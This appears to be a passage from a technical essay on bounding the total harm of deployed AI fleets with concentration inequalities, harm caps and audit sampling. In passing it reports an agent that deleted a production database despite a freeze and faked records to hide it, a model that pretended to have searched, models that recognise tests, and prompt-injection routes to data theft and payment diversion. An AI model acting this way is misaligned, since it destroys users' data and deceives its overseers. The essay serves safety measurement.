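No published work seems to apply Barlow and Sherlock's bound to a fleet of AI interactions. The closest work uses older inequalities for narrower purposes. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) uses Bennett's inequality to certify updates to a coding agent, with the same cap for every item in its sample. *CASEL* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit the average harmful loss of the actions that a tool-using agent may carry out without intervention. Neither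 bounds the total harm of a deployed fleet whose interactions have different caps.

### What the sum insured bounds

The sum insured is an unusually good cap because the contract limits what the insurer has to pay to that amount, however bad the flood is. The flood can still do more damage than that, and the owner bears the rest. The sum also leaves out injuries and the losses of uninsured neighbours. The flood study therefore bounds what the insurer pays and does not try to bound the total harm done by floods.

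An AI operator can use caps of the same kind to bound its own liability. To bound the total harm, each cap has to cover harm to everyone affected, including people who have no contract with the operator. Proposed caps fall well short of this in different ways.

### Spending limits

A spending limit enforced by the payment system is the closest equivalent to a sum insured, but it has to apply to the whole interaction. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between AI agents on blockchains, explains that an agent can stay within a limit on single transactions and still overspend by repeating payments or splitting them up. An agent limited to $100 per payment, with no limit on the number of payments, can spend the entire account balance.

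Even a cumulative limit can allow the wrong set of payments. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to make four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves an original recipient and one alternative for each payment, and allows at most one switch to an alternative. The limit on money sent to alternatives must be at least 12 units, because the agent may legitimately switch the largest payment. But a 12-unit limit also lets the agent switch all three of the 4-unit payments, which the payer did not allow.

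Now suppose the 12-unit payment should go to its alternative, but the payment system can't yet verify this. An attacker who controls the agent sends the 12 units to the outdated original recipient, then sends the three 4-unit payments to their alternatives, which uses up the 12 units allowed. Every payment meets the rules, but all 24 units go to the wrong recipients. If the system allows only one payment to an alternative, the worst case falls to 16 units. Zheng and colleagues prove that no system can do better if it has to complete every approved plan without knowing which is current.

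The harm cap for this interaction is therefore 24 units under the spending limit or 16 under the limit on switches, not 12. Both figures include only the money sent to the wrong recipients, not fees or further losses, such as those of a supplier who wasn't paid.

Trading agents need several limits at once. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, a 2026 proposal, includes limits on order value, position size, total exposure, daily loss and the number of orders. The maximum order value multiplied by the maximum number of orders caps what the agent can spend. If the agent can only buy shares outright, this also caps its trading loss, because a share can't fall below zero. If it can sell borrowed shares, its loss has no such cap, because the price of buying them back can rise indefinitely. A daily loss limit can stop further trades, but it can't prevent a sudden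 price jump from pushing the loss past it.

The harm cap also has to be based on the limit the agent actually applies, which may be out of date. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical company that authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then notices a mistake and lowers the limit to $10,000 during the negotiations. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it commits the company to more than $10,000. The cap for that purchase would have to be based on $20,000.

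A shared budget caps total spending with certainty, which a Bennett-type inequality cannot do. If all the high-privilege tasks in the example fleet drew on one budget of 300 units, their combined spending could never exceed 300 units, even if a faulty update made all 1,000 fail together. The operator therefore needs neither failure probabilities nor independence to bound that part of the harm.

### Permissions and words

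Permissions rule out whole kinds of damage. For example, an agent without write access to a database can't delete it. The software has to enforce the restriction, because an agent may ignore an instruction. Trout and colleagues cite a Replit coding agent that was told to freeze all changes but deleted a production database and faked about 4,000 records to cover up the loss.

Read access can be dangerous too. Xu and colleagues' rules assume that a read-only action can't cause a claimable loss, which is reasonable if the concern is deleted or altered data. But *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted material and can communicate with the outside world can be used to steal that data, because instructions hidden in the material can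 direct it to send the data out. The cap for such an agent depends on how much the data would be worth to a thief and how much its exposure would hurt the people it describes.

Some of the worst harms require no permissions beyond producing text. Air Canada's customer service chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. Limiting the refunds the chatbot could issue would not have helped, because the airline was liable for what the chatbot told the customer. Trout and colleagues also mention a Minnesota solar company's lawsuit against Google over false statements in AI search results that allegedly cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. In other lawsuits, families blame AI systems for deaths.

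These cases undermine a convenient assumption in the example fleet, that the harm an interaction can do depends on what the software is allowed to change. In that example, chats have a cap of one unit and high-privilege tasks have a cap of 100. The assumption is often a sensible first approximation for agent tasks, but a chat can contribute to a death, and no setting in the operator's software can rule that out. An operator who gives chats a low cap is either leaving such harms out of the total or assuming they won't happen.

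### Insurance limits

An insurance policy's limit caps the insurer's payout but not the harm itself. In Xu and colleagues' model, the basic payout is min(max(S − D, 0), C), where S is the loss, D is the deductible and C is the policy limit. For a loss of $5 million, a deductible of $100,000 and a limit of $1 million, the insurer pays $1 million and someone else bears the other $4 million.

*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) distinguishes usage caps in subscription software from insurance policy limits. When a service stops at its usage cap, the extra use never takes place, whereas a loss can keep growing at the policyholder's expense after a policy reaches its limit. A payment system that blocks a transfer works like a usage cap, so it can cap harm in a way that a policy limit can't.

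Leung and colleagues include a bounded maximum loss among their six criteria for insurability. They consider that errors such as invented facts meet this criterion because a contract or claim limit bounds the loss, which is correct for the insurer. The AI liability policies they list include one with a $25 million limit and another with a $50 million limit. An insurer could use these amounts as individual caps in Barlow and Sherlock's inequality, but if the operator used them, it would bound only what its insurers might pay.

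The operator's liability can be lower still. Xu and colleagues note that AI providers often disclaim responsibility for consequential damages, leaving users with uncompensated losses. An incident could then ruin a customer and cost the operator almost nothing. A liability cap is useful for deciding how much money to hold in reserve, but using it in a public statement about how much harm the system does would be misleading.

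### Scores with a maximum

Other caps exist only because someone chose a scale. *CASEL* labels harmful loss with a number between 0 and 1, so the cap is 1. This makes Hoeffding's inequality valid for the average label, but it doesn't establish that the worst possible action is only twice as bad as one labelled 0.5.

Suppose auditors score harm from 0 to 100 and give 100 to any incident that kills someone. An incident with one death then adds as much to the total as an incident with fifty. The bound on the total score is still correct, but it doesn't bound the number of deaths. On many severity scales, each step also stands for roughly ten times as much harm as the one below, so adding up scores doesn't give total harm even when no incident reaches the top. The operator would first have to convert each score into an amount of harm, and the highest category usually has no upper limit.

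The same objection applies to the cap of 100 units for high-privilege tasks. The cap is credible only if something outside the scale prevents a larger loss, such as a tested backup that limits the damage from a deleted database to one day's work.

### Harm that spreads

Harm can spread from one AI interaction to others. Trout and colleagues discuss contagious prompt injections, which are hidden instructions that get an AI agent to pass them on to other agents. As of mid-2026, they knew only of demonstrations of such attacks. An early, mild case of harm spreading between conversations involved Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023. Users got the chatbot to adopt an "evil" persona and posted the results online, where the chatbot found them in later conversations. The persona then became easier to bring out.

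Suppose one compromised agent task spreads instructions to 10,000 chats, each of which does one unit of harm. If the operator assigns all 10,000 units to the original task, the cap for that task has to be at least 10,000, and so does the cap for any other interaction that could start such a chain. If the operator instead assigns one unit to each chat, the caps stay low, but the chats failed for the same reason, so they are not independent and the inequalities don't apply. Changing how the harm is assigned can't solve both problems, but software that limits how many other interactions a task can influence would make the first option more practical.

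Caps based on past incidents also become outdated. Trout and colleagues estimate that recorded incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, though they warn that the data are noisy and mix very different kinds of incident. Over a similar period, the worst incidents seem to have become more severe as people gave AI systems more consequential work. Severity affects the variance more than frequency does, because the variance depends on the square of the harm. If failures became a fifth as frequent but ten times as harmful, the variance per interaction would be about 20 times higher.

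### The effect of one enormous cap

A cautious operator might choose a cap so high that nobody could dispute it. Suppose the cap for the 1,000 high-privilege tasks is one million units instead of 100, and the rest of the fleet is unchanged. We again assume that every failure does its full capped harm. The expected number of high-privilege failures is still 0.01, but expected total harm rises to about 10,200 units and the variance to about 10 billion.

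In Bennett's inequality, V/c*² is now 0.01, so h has to reach about 460 for the bound to fall to 1%. This happens at u ≈ 120, where the excess is 120 × 10 billion / 1 million, or about 1.2 million units. Separate caps can't improve on this because nearly all the variance comes from the interactions with the highest cap.

The true 99% point of this fleet is only about 350 units, because the chance that any high-privilege task fails is 0.995%, just under the 1% that a 99% limit excludes. The true 99.1% point is over a million units. Even a perfectly calculated 99% limit can therefore leave out a disaster that has almost a 1% chance of happening, so an operator should always report more than one confidence level when a few failures could dominate the total.

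The bound remains very high even if the disaster is far less likely. Suppose a failed high-privilege task usually does 100 units of harm, and only 1 failure in 10,000 does a million units. The chance of a million-unit event anywhere in the fleet is about one in a million. Expected harm is about 200 units, almost the same as in the original fleet. The true 99% point stays very close to 293, but Bennett's excess is still about 388,000 units.

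In this situation, cruder inequalities give lower limits. With the same inputs, Markov's inequality limits total harm to about 20,000 units and Chebyshev's to about 10,200, and neither depends on the cap. All these limits are valid when the inputs are correct, and the operator can calculate them before seeing any outcomes and use the lowest. But even 10,200 units is about 35 times the true 99% point.

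### Counting the largest harms separately

A better method is to choose a threshold and divide the total in two. The first part adds up the interactions' harms, counting each only up to the threshold. With a threshold of 100 units, an interaction that does 40 units of harm counts as 40, and one that does a million counts as 100. No interaction can contribute more than 100 to this part, whatever its real cap, so the individual-cap inequality applies. The second part is the number of interactions whose harm exceeded the threshold.

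In the fleet where every high-privilege failure does a million units of harm, the first part is the same as in the original example fleet, and B₁ bounds it at 349 units with 99% probability. The probability of two or more failures among the high-privilege tasks is about 0.005%. The operator can therefore state that harm counted up to 100 units per interaction totals at most 349 units, and that at most one interaction exceeds 100 units. The probability that either claim is wrong is at most about 1.005%.

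The result is better still if only 1 high-privilege failure in 10,000 is that large. The probability that no interaction exceeds the threshold is then about 99.9999%, and when none does, total harm equals the first part. Allowing a one-in-a-million chance of larger events therefore replaces Bennett's limit of about 388,000 units with an ordinary limit of about 349 on total harm.

This differs from setting aside particular tasks in advance, because the threshold applies to every interaction. If a chat that nobody considered dangerous does 5,000 units of harm, it counts as 100 in the first part and as one larger event in the second. The operator only has to choose the threshold before looking at the results. A lower threshold gives a tighter limit on the first part, but the count then has to cover more of the serious harm. For the example fleet, a threshold of 10 units would reduce the limit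 on the first part from 349 to about 312, and every high-privilege failure would count as a larger event.

The count needs its own failure probability, and tiny probabilities matter across millions of interactions. If 1 chat in 100 million did more than 100 units of harm, the example fleet would have about a 9% chance of at least one such chat. A sample of a few thousand audits would almost certainly contain no such chat, so estimating a probability this small takes other methods.

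The method also puts no limit on the size of the larger events. Actuaries often describe losses above a threshold with a separate distribution, and Gomes calls the generalized Pareto distribution standard for catastrophes. In the simplest form of that distribution, the probability that a larger event exceeds x is (threshold/x)^α, and a lower α makes extreme events more common. If α is above 1, the average size of a larger event is α/(α − 1) times the threshold, which is three times the threshold at α = 1.5 and eleven times at α = 1.1. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite.

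A few incidents can't settle which of these applies. The standard error of an estimate of α from k events above the threshold is roughly α/√k, so an estimate of 1.5 from 20 events is compatible with anything from about 0.8 to 2.2. Over that range, the average harm goes from infinite to less than twice the threshold. If α is 2 or less, the variance of uncapped harm is infinite, so Bennett's and Chebyshev's inequalities give no bound. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite too, and even Markov's inequality gives no bound.

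Harm is finite because there is only so much to destroy, but for some AI failures the maximum is too high to be a useful cap. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than about $50 billion and virtually none for larger ones, such as AI-assisted bioterrorism or a loss of control over an advanced system. An insurer can limit its own losses by excluding these events from its policies. The operator of an AI system can also leave them out of its calculation, but the resulting limit covers only the remaining harm, so the operator should list the exclusions next to the figure.

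## What a small random audit can establish

An operator that has set its harm caps still needs failure probabilities, which are the hardest input to get. Bennett's inequality uses the expected harm and variance of each interaction, but for rare harms the expected harm nearly determines the variance. If Xᵢ lies between 0 and bᵢ, then Xᵢ² is at most bᵢXᵢ, so the variance is at most bᵢ times the expected harm. Rare all-or-nothing failures come very close to that maximum. An operator that doesn't know how often chats fail therefore doesn't know their variance either.

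A random audit is the most direct source of information. In the simplest case, every interaction has a cap of one unit and does either one unit of harm or none. Auditors examine n interactions chosen uniformly at random and recognise every failure they see.

### Zero failures

If a share q of interactions fail, each audit finds nothing with probability 1 − q, and all n audits find nothing with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The limit on q is the rate at which such a clean audit would have a probability of only δ, the error the operator accepts. Solving (1 − q)ⁿ = δ gives

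q = 1 − δ^(1/n).

If 3,000 audited interactions contain no failures and δ = 5%, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.0998%, or about 9,980 failures in ten million interactions. The example fleet has about 109 expected failures, so the limit is about 90 times that number, even with the best possible audit result.

A better analysis of the same audit cannot lower this limit. Suppose a method reported a rate of at most 0.05% whenever an audit of 3,000 interactions found no harm. If the true rate were 0.06%, the audit would find no harm about 17% of the time, and the reported bound would be wrong each time.

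For small q, the formula is close to ln(1/δ)/n. Since ln 20 is about 3, the 95% limit after n clean audits is about 3/n, known as the *rule of three*. The 99% limit is about 4.6/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons for any n above 30. A surgeon who has had no deaths in 100 operations can only rule out a death rate above about 3%.

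The operator has to fix the number of audits in advance. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) states this condition for audits of a tool that flags AI-written text, where a limit below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean audits. Repeating a batch of 3,000 audits until one batch has no failures breaks this condition. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, three batches have about a 14% chance of including at least one with no failures. An operator that finds a failure and fixes the cause needs new audits to certify the repaired system, because the old ones influenced the repair.

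Last month's interactions are a fixed set, so the exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes sampling without replacement. It gives a limit of 9,979 failures, almost the same as before.

Missed failures matter more. If auditors recognise at least 80% of the failures they examine, the operator has to divide the limit by 0.8, which raises it to about 12,500. The operator needs separate evidence for the 80%, such as the share of known failures that auditors recognise when these are mixed in with the audits.

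### Where the audits have to be

Many operators have staff read only the conversations that an automatic classifier flags as suspicious. This can find many failures, but it gives no upper limit on how many the classifier missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* for filters that select documents for review, as in legal discovery. Reviewers would see exactly the same thing if every unselected document were relevant, so a valid limit has to allow for that possibility.

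They also prove a limit on how much cleverer ways of choosing interactions can reduce the number of audits. Suppose an operator wants to certify that there are fewer than m failures among N interactions. The certificate may be wrong with probability at most δ, and the operator accepts a probability β of failing to get one when there are no failures. Any procedure that meets these requirements needs at least (1 − β − δ)N/m audits on average when there are no failures, even if auditors choose each interaction based on what they have already found.

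For ten million interactions, m = 1,000 and both error probabilities at 5%, any procedure needs at least 9,000 audits. A plain random audit needs about 29,900, so no procedure could reduce the number of audits by more than a factor of about three. The theorem applies to the number of failures, so an operator that cares about the amount of harm can still gain by auditing high-cap interactions more often.

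### When auditors find failures

The *Clopper–Pearson limit* extends the same reasoning to any number of failures. After k failures in n audits, it is the highest rate at which k or fewer failures would still have a probability of at least δ. With k = 0, this is the formula above. The limit is called exact because it uses the binomial distribution instead of an approximation, but its probability of falling below the true rate is often less than δ.

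Finding one failure in 3,000 audits, rather than none, raises the 95% limit from about 9,980 to about 15,800 failures in ten million. In the example fleet, this would happen about 3% of the time, and the limit would then be 145 times the expected number of failures. The operator can't discard the failure as unrepresentative, because the 95% guarantee is calculated over all the samples the operator might have drawn.

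### Limits that use the sample variance

Clopper–Pearson limits apply to counts of failures. When harm comes in degrees, an *empirical Bernstein bound* can limit its average using the variance observed in the audits. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, give the following limit for harms between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ:

average harm ≤ sample average + √(2V̂L/n) + 7L/(3(n − 1)), where L = ln(2/δ)

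and V̂ is the sample variance. The proof joins two limits, each with an error probability of δ/2. One is Bennett's inequality, slightly loosened, which would give

sample average + σ√(2L/n) + L/(3n)

if the true standard deviation σ were known. The other says that σ exceeds the sample standard deviation by at most √(2L/(n − 1)). Putting this into Bennett's inequality adds about 2L/n, and 2 + ⅓ makes the 7/3 in the formula.

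After 3,000 clean audits, the sample variance is zero, so only the last term remains. It gives a limit of 0.287%, nearly three times the exact limit. Six-sevenths of that 0.287% allows for the true variance being higher than the sample variance.

Without that allowance, the operator would put a variance of zero into Bennett's inequality and get a 95% limit of 0.033%. If the true rate were just above 0.033%, about 37% of audits would be clean, and the limit would be wrong that often, when a 95% limit should be wrong at most 5% of the time.

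The next table compares 95% limits for all-or-nothing failures in 3,000 audits.

| Failures found | Rate in the sample | Clopper–Pearson | Maurer–Pontil | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.100% | 0.287% | 2.23% |
| 1 | 0.033% | 0.158% | 0.41% | 2.27% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.258% | 0.54% | 2.33% |
| 30 | 1% | 1.35% | 1.78% | 3.23% |

Using the variance improves greatly on Hoeffding's inequality, but the exact Clopper–Pearson limit is better still unless harms are graded and auditors find a fair number of them. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 audited interactions each did 0.05 units of harm, with a cap of one unit. The sample average is 0.005 units. Clopper–Pearson would have to count each of the 300 as a full unit of harm, giving a limit of about 0.11 units per interaction. The Maurer–Pontil limit is 0.0086, about 13 times lower, because the harms vary so little.

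Later work has tightened these bounds. *Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2024) calculates that splitting the error evenly makes Maurer and Pontil's 95% interval about 11% wider than necessary in large samples, and offers a sharper version. *Empirical Bernstein in smooth Banach spaces* (2024) describes an interval by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas whose width in large samples matches that of a Bernstein interval with known variance. *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Bounds for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables* (2025) improves the bounds on the variance. These improvements mostly affect the square-root term, which is zero after a clean audit.

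### A certificate with an estimated variance

Some applications skip the allowance for unknown variance. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* describes a coding agent that stores lessons from past tasks and keeps a new lesson only if it improves results on 50 validation tasks. To certify the overall gain, its authors test the agent on 100 other tasks and subtract a margin that they call the one-sided Bennett radius:

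(s²/M) · h⁻¹(M²L/(Ns²)).

Here N is the number of tasks, s² is an upper limit on the variance of the change in a task's score, M is the most by which a change can exceed its average, L is ln(1/δ), and h is the function in Bennett's inequality. With N = 100, M = 1, s² = 0.025 and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.8 percentage points, so a measured gain of 17.2 points implies a true gain of at least 12.4 points.

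The 0.025 is the rounded variance of 24,600 score differences, pooled from comparisons made while the agent was collecting lessons. Because it is an estimate rather than a confidence limit, the stated 95% confidence doesn't cover the chance that it is too low. The pooled comparisons were also between successive versions of the agent, whose scores differed by less than one point on average, while the certified gain compares the original agent with the final one.

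The same work derives another variance limit from how inconsistently the original agent solved its tasks. With the reported numbers, this limit is at least 0.115. The margin would then be about 9.2 points, and the certified gain would fall to about 8. That is still an improvement, but an operator working with rare harms couldn't count on one, since its pooled variance might well be zero.

### From the audit limit to total harm

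For harm already done, the audit limit is enough without Bennett's inequality. If each of last month's interactions could cause at most one unit of harm, 3,000 clean audits bound the total at 9,979 units. An operator needs the inequality for a future period, when the number of failures can exceed its expected value by chance.

The operator can use the audit's upper limit on q in Bennett's inequality because the expected harm and the variance both rise with q at such low rates. Interactions can have different failure probabilities, because if q is the average over N interactions, their variances add up to at most Nq(1 − q).

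With q = 0.0998%, the expected number of failures is at most about 9,980 and the variance is about 9,970. Bennett's inequality adds only about 305 failures at 99% confidence, which gives an upper bound of about 10,285. The audit limit is wrong at most 5% of the time and the Bennett bound at most 1%, so the combined bound is wrong at most 6% of the time, even if the two errors are related.

To keep the overall error at 5%, the operator has to divide it between the two steps, and an even split is wasteful.

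| Error allowed for the audit | Error allowed for Bennett | Audit limit | Bennett excess | Limit on future failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 12,290 | 302 | 12,590 |
| 4% | 1% | 10,720 | 316 | 11,040 |
| 4.9% | 0.1% | 10,050 | 375 | 10,420 |

Giving Bennett's inequality almost none of the error lowers the audit limit by thousands and makes Bennett's small excess only slightly larger. The choice of inequality hardly matters here, since even Chebyshev's would add only about 1,000 failures at 99% confidence. Bennett's excess matters once the limit on expected failures is in the hundreds. At a limit of 100, it adds about 32 failures, but reaching that limit with a uniform audit takes about 300,000 clean audits.

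Uniform audits are much weaker when caps are unequal. Of 3,000 random audits in the example fleet, about 30 would be agent tasks, and there is a 74% chance that none would be a high-privilege task. If the operator knows only that at most 9,980 interactions failed, it has to allow for the worst case, in which all 1,000 high-privilege tasks and 8,980 agent tasks failed. The total harm in that case could be 189,800 units, compared with an expected total of 199.

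A more basic objection is that carrying a confidence limit into further calculations to be conservative may backfire, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. They recommend instead starting with a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses what the analyst knew about the rate before the audit, and updating it with the audit results.

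This is good advice for weighing costs and benefits, where treating 9,980 failures as the expected number could lead to a bad decision. But the expected number depends heavily on the prior. After 3,000 clean audits, a prior that makes all failure rates equally likely gives an expected 3,330 failures in ten million. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for someone with little information, gives about 1,670. An operator who knows more, for instance from a similar earlier system, could choose a much better prior than either. The confidence limit is still the right input for a guarantee that doesn't depend on such knowledge.

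### How much a clean safety test proves

AI companies often cite a different kind of clean result, a model's good performance on a fixed set of test prompts. Kaur (2026) asks how much such a result should change beliefs in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. She defines a test's *evidential ceiling* as the largest factor by which one result, on a given testing budget, can shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk.

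Suppose a risky model does harm at rate p and an acceptable one at a lower rate, rp. A clean result on n independent tests multiplies the odds that the model is risky by

[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ.

To bring the odds down to a fraction τ of what they were, the number of tests has to be at least

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)], or roughly ln(1/τ)/(p(1 − r)).

If the risky failure rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, finding no failures in 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the risky rate over the acceptable one by 0.77. If the rates are instead 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000, finding no failures in 3,000 audited chats multiplies those odds by 0.985, which is almost no evidence.

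τ depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If it is 100 times as bad and the prior odds are even, τ should be 0.01. That takes 915 clean tests at a harm rate of 1% and about 921,000 at 1 in 100,000. A less demanding standard is that a model with harm rate p has less than a 5% chance of passing every test. This takes 299 tests at a rate of 1% and 299,572 at 1 in 100,000.

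Kaur compared eight published test suites with these requirements. The suites ranged from 250 to 2,100 prompts. Seven had at least the 299 needed for a 1% harm rate, but none had the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would have a 59% chance of completing AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, without a failure. The comparison shows what tests of these sizes could establish rather than how good each suite is, because the harm rates are assumed and two of the suites don't measure harmful answers to dangerous requests.

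How much a clean result shows depends on how rare the harm is. A risky model with a harm rate of 1% would probably fail several times in 520 prompts, so seeing no failures is stronger evidence of safety than seeing one is of danger. For much rarer harms, one failure is much stronger evidence than a clean result.

Skilled testers can also do better than a fixed list of prompts. In one of her illustrations, a testing campaign gets a harmful answer from 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. A campaign that gets no harmful answer is then as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. The operator would have to measure both percentages on models known to be risky or acceptable. Even then, the result would show what testers can make the model do, not how often it does harm in use.

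A test may report harm per prompt but not per answer. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce such an answer. But the model answered each prompt five times, and the report didn't say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so the harm rate per answer, which matters more to users, can't be calculated. Related prompts also carry less information than independent ones, so all these sample sizes overstate the evidence.

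### Test prompts and real traffic

A clean result on test prompts, however many there are, limits the failure rate on prompts of that kind. It puts no limit on failures in deployment without an assumption linking the test prompts to real use. Kaur proves this simply with a model that fails on only one type of request, which is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all real use. The model can pass the test and then fail nearly every user. Random audits of real interactions avoid this problem for past harm because the sample comes from the same set of interactions that the limit covers.

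Using two standard measures of text similarity, Kaur found that prompts in two popular safety benchmarks resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. This shows only that the benchmarks differ from ordinary use. They may be closer to real attacks, as their designers intended, but she knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

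Models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It classified as tests at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of traditional tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

They instead take real conversations with an earlier model, remove everything after a chosen user message, and have the new model write the next answer. This requires a much weaker linking assumption, that people will use the new model much as they used the old one and that the simulation reproduces the tools the new model will have. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's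 set of difficult prompts.

The predicted rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared the simulation's predictions with the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. Its worst error involved a model that used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. An operator that put 1.7 into Bennett's inequality would get a limit far below the true total. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might reduce.

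Sample size limits this method too. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of conversations, or 300 in 10 million. They also note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of it appearing at least once is about 10%.

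## Auditing in proportion to the harm cap

Uniform audits give a very high limit on the example fleet's total harm because they rarely select the interactions with the highest caps. Financial auditors have long had a similar problem. Most of a company's records are correct, an overstated record can be wrong by at most its recorded value, and auditors can check only a few. They therefore give larger records a higher chance of selection.

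### Sampling by the dollar

Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells began working on the problem in the late 1950s. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a report by a panel of the US National Research Council, explains why ordinary survey methods did not suit him. When a sample contains no errors, the usual formula makes no allowance for undetected ones, and it is also unreliable when the sample contains a few. In one simulation in the report, 1% of records were overstated. With a sample of 100 records, the true total error exceeded the upper end of the 95% interval 48.5% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%. With a sample of 800, it still did so 14.4% of the time.

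Stringer presented his solution, *monetary-unit sampling*, in 1963. It treats each recorded dollar as a separate item. Auditors draw dollars at random and check the record each dollar belongs to, so a $10,000 invoice is 100 times as likely to be checked as a $100 invoice. They then compute the record's *taint*, which is the error divided by the recorded value. An invoice recorded at $100 that should have been $80 has a taint of 0.2.

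For an AI fleet, the harm cap takes the place of the recorded value. Auditors draw interaction i with probability bᵢ/B, where B is the fleet's exposure, and its taint is Xᵢ/bᵢ. The average taint over all possible draws is

Σ (bᵢ/B) × (Xᵢ/bᵢ) = (Σ Xᵢ)/B.

The caps cancel, so total harm is the average taint multiplied by the exposure, B. No taint exceeds 1, so if the average taint is θ, the probability that a draw finds some harm is at least θ. The probability that n draws all find none is then at most (1 − θ)ⁿ. If none of them finds harm, the zero-failure formula gives a 95% upper limit on total harm of B × (1 − 0.05^(1/n)).

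The next table compares three ways to spend 3,000 audits on the example fleet, assuming that none of them finds any harm.

| Selection | Chats audited | Agent tasks audited | High-privilege tasks audited | 95% limit on total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2,970 | 30 | 0.3 | 189,800 |
| In proportion to the cap | 2,702 | 270 | 27 | 10,970 |
| All high-privilege tasks, the rest in proportion to the cap | 1,818 | 182 | 1,000 | 16,300 |

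Sampling tasks in proportion to their harm cap lowers the upper limit on total harm by a factor of about 17. With a uniform audit, the limit has to allow for undetected failures in all the high-privilege tasks. Proportional sampling avoids this problem because each unit of possible harm has the same chance of being selected, whichever class of task it is in. If auditors sampled any class less often than this, the worst case would be for the harm to be concentrated in that class.

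The limit is still about 55 times the fleet's expected harm of 199 units, because chats make up 90% of the exposure and a sample of 2,702 chats is too small to show that failures are as rare as 1 in 100,000. Lowering the limit to 1,000 units would take about 33,000 clean draws.

Auditors often examine the largest records separately. *A representative sampling plan for auditing health insurance claims* (Cohen and Naus, 2007) recommends checking every extremely large claim and leaving these out of the random sample. The third row of the table shows that checking every high-privilege task would be wasteful in the example fleet, where these tasks make up less than 1% of the exposure. But suppose each of them had a cap of one million units. With 3,000 proportional draws, the limit would be about a million units. If auditors instead checked all 1,000 high-privilege tasks and found no harm, the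 limit would be 16,300, as in the table. An enormous cap makes Bennett's inequality almost useless for forecasting, but it has little effect on a limit on past harm if few interactions have such a cap and auditors can check them all.

### When the audit finds partial harm

Suppose that two of the 3,000 proportional draws find harm, with taints of 0.8 and 0.1. Auditors could count both as full failures and use the Clopper–Pearson limit, which gives about 23,000 units. The *Stringer bound* makes use of the taints. If pⱼ is the Clopper–Pearson limit after j failures, and z₁, z₂ and so on are the taints from largest to smallest, the bound on the average taint is

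p₀ + (p₁ − p₀)z₁ + (p₂ − p₁)z₂ + …

The bound starts from the limit for an audit that finds no harm. For each harm found, it adds the harm's taint times the amount one more full failure would have raised the limit. Here the sum is 0.0998% + 0.8 × 0.0582% + 0.1 × 0.0517%, or 0.152%, which gives about 16,700 units.

Although auditors have used the bound for decades, nobody has proved that it works for every sample size at the confidence levels they need. The National Research Council panel found strong evidence from simulations that the bound fails no more often than stated, and that it is often much too high. The panel also noted that the auditing literature offers no explanation of the formula, even an intuitive one. *On the asymptotic behaviour of the Stringer bound* (Pap and van Zuijlen, 1996) proved that the bound is safe for large samples at confidence levels of 50% or more. It can fail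 at lower levels, which auditors don't need. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021) still described the bound's coverage at the levels auditors need as unknown.

Auditors now have alternatives with proofs. One is to count each taint at random as either a full failure or none, so that a taint of 0.8 counts as a failure with probability 0.8, and then use the Clopper–Pearson limit. *Modified Stringer bounds* (Pap and van Zuijlen, 2000) shows that this "all or nothing" method is valid at every sample size. However, the limit depends partly on the random draws. In the example, it would be about 11,000 units with probability 18%, 17,400 with probability 74%, and 23,000 with probability 8%.

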